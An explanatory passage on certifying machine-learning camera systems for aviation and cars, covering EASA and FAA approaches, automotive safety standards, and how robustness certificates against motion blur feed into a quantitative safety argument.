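Standards bodies are meant to fill in the details that EASA leaves open. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing one document under two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. As Cofer described the draft in 2023, developers would use the operational design domain to define the training and test data, then show that the trained model generalises and is stable and robust. They would also check that the version on the aircraft's computer keeps these properties. In 2026, Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* described the standard as still in development.

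Cofer expected a process like the draft to support even the highest criticality for networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, but explicitly excluded images: "Complex NN will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives." For low criticality, Cofer proposed testing the model as a black box against its requirements and providing some extra information about its data and design. A camera system that only gives the crew additional information might qualify this way, but one that steers the aircraft would not. The forecast is more than three years old and verifiers have improved since, but the competition results are not strong evidence against it for full-size camera images.

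The FAA began formal work on the subject in about 2022, later than EASA, and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before developing broader standards. It agrees on the necessary evidence with each applicant in documents called issue papers. A company with one well-understood camera could benefit from the FAA's approach because it can argue for a fault range specific to that device, but the next applicant has no general rule to follow.

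Neither approach yet establishes how much evidence is enough. A 2024 NASA report lists kinds of evidence for learned components, including formal methods, but does not specify what would be sufficient for a given level of criticality. EASA plans to publish a third issue of the concept paper as part of a phase from 2024 to 2027.

### Sensor limits in the road-vehicle standards

Carmakers divide hazards differently. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as an image sensor that stops working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as low sun dazzling a healthy camera. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer looks for "triggering conditions" such as glare, judges whether they can lead to dangerous behaviour, and improves the design or restricts its use. It also has to search for dangerous conditions it has not yet thought of.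 ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both standards to AI components and includes requirements for their data and the safety argument.

The standards address sensor limits more directly than a general demand for robustness would, because they start with a physical cause and trace its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. Cracked glass and sun glare may both cause a model to miss the same pedestrian, but the standards analyse them differently. They do not specify how many pixels of blur a model must tolerate, so the manufacturer has to set and defend the acceptance criteria.

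### From a robustness certificate to a safety argument

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that locates the runway during an approach, and it has robustness certificates against motion blur for a set of test images. To turn these certificates into an argument for certification, the company has to fill several gaps.

The company first needs to justify its fault range. If the camera's focal length is f pixels, it rotates at ω radians per second and the exposure lasts t seconds, the blur near the image centre is roughly f·ω·t pixels long. With f = 1,000, a rotation of 20 degrees per second (0.35 radians per second) and an exposure of 5 milliseconds, the blur is about 1.7 pixels, so a limit of three pixels would leave a reasonable margin. Aviation has established vibration tests for equipment, so the company can measure the rotation on the actual mount. It could also photograph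 a target with the shaking camera and compare the result with the blur formula, but there seems to be no accepted rule for how close the match must be. A limit for dirt is harder to justify, because no equation sets a maximum amount. The company would have to rely on cleaning, inspections and a monitor.

The images must also represent the operational design domain. Five conditions (such as distance, light, weather, runway surface and approach angle) with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, before counting different airports. MLEAP identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even some of them, and all needed expert interpretation. Cofer raises the idea of measuring coverage in scenarios instead of pixels, by describing scenes in a script and generating images from it. That would make gaps easier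 to find, but the company would have to show that the generated scenes resemble real ones, and there is no accepted method for that either.

Even a perfect test set cannot guarantee how a model will behave on images outside it. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, by Clavière, presents work at Collins on mathematical guarantees for unseen inputs. For a model with very few inputs, a verifier can divide the whole operating range into small cells and prove a property in each. Five inputs with ten intervals each make 100,000 cells, which is manageable, but even a small image has far too many inputs for this method.

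For a camera, the company has to use statistics. As with random blur lengths, if 3,000 independently drawn images all have certificates, then at most about one in a thousand images lacks one, at 95% confidence. But pictures from the same approach resemble each other. If all the images come from 400 flights, there may be closer to 400 independent samples, and the same calculation shows only that at most about 0.75% of flights have a problem. Researchers have also tried to calculate how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its test data. Belkacem and colleagues obtained precise limits for moderately sized networks, but their results for deep networks were inconclusive. Although the statistics of sampling are well established, there is no established method for showing that a deep vision model meets aviation's failure rates.

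The company must then show that the proof applies to the installed model. It can solve most of this problem by running the verifier on the converted network instead of the original, but it must still account for differences in rounding and qualify the verifier.

Finally, the safety assessment concerns the aircraft and has established methods. Engineers list the system's dangerous failures and calculate how combinations of events could cause them. Cima and colleagues applied this approach to a camera system that detects other aircraft, together with software that tracks objects over time and a monitor that checks the images. The right numbers for this calculation are hard to find. An error rate per frame is not enough, because tracking can compensate for scattered errors but not for a run of them just before landing.

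Suppose blur exceeds the proved range once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000. If every missed event leads to a wrong runway position, the system fails once in a million hours. For large aircraft, this would meet the usual limit for a "major" failure, one in 100,000 hours, but not the limit for a "hazardous" one, one in ten million. A second sensor could bring the system within the stricter limit if it still works when the camera does not. The robustness certificate only rules out wrong answers on the proved images within the blur range, so the company still has to measure how often blur exceeds that range and how often the monitor misses it.
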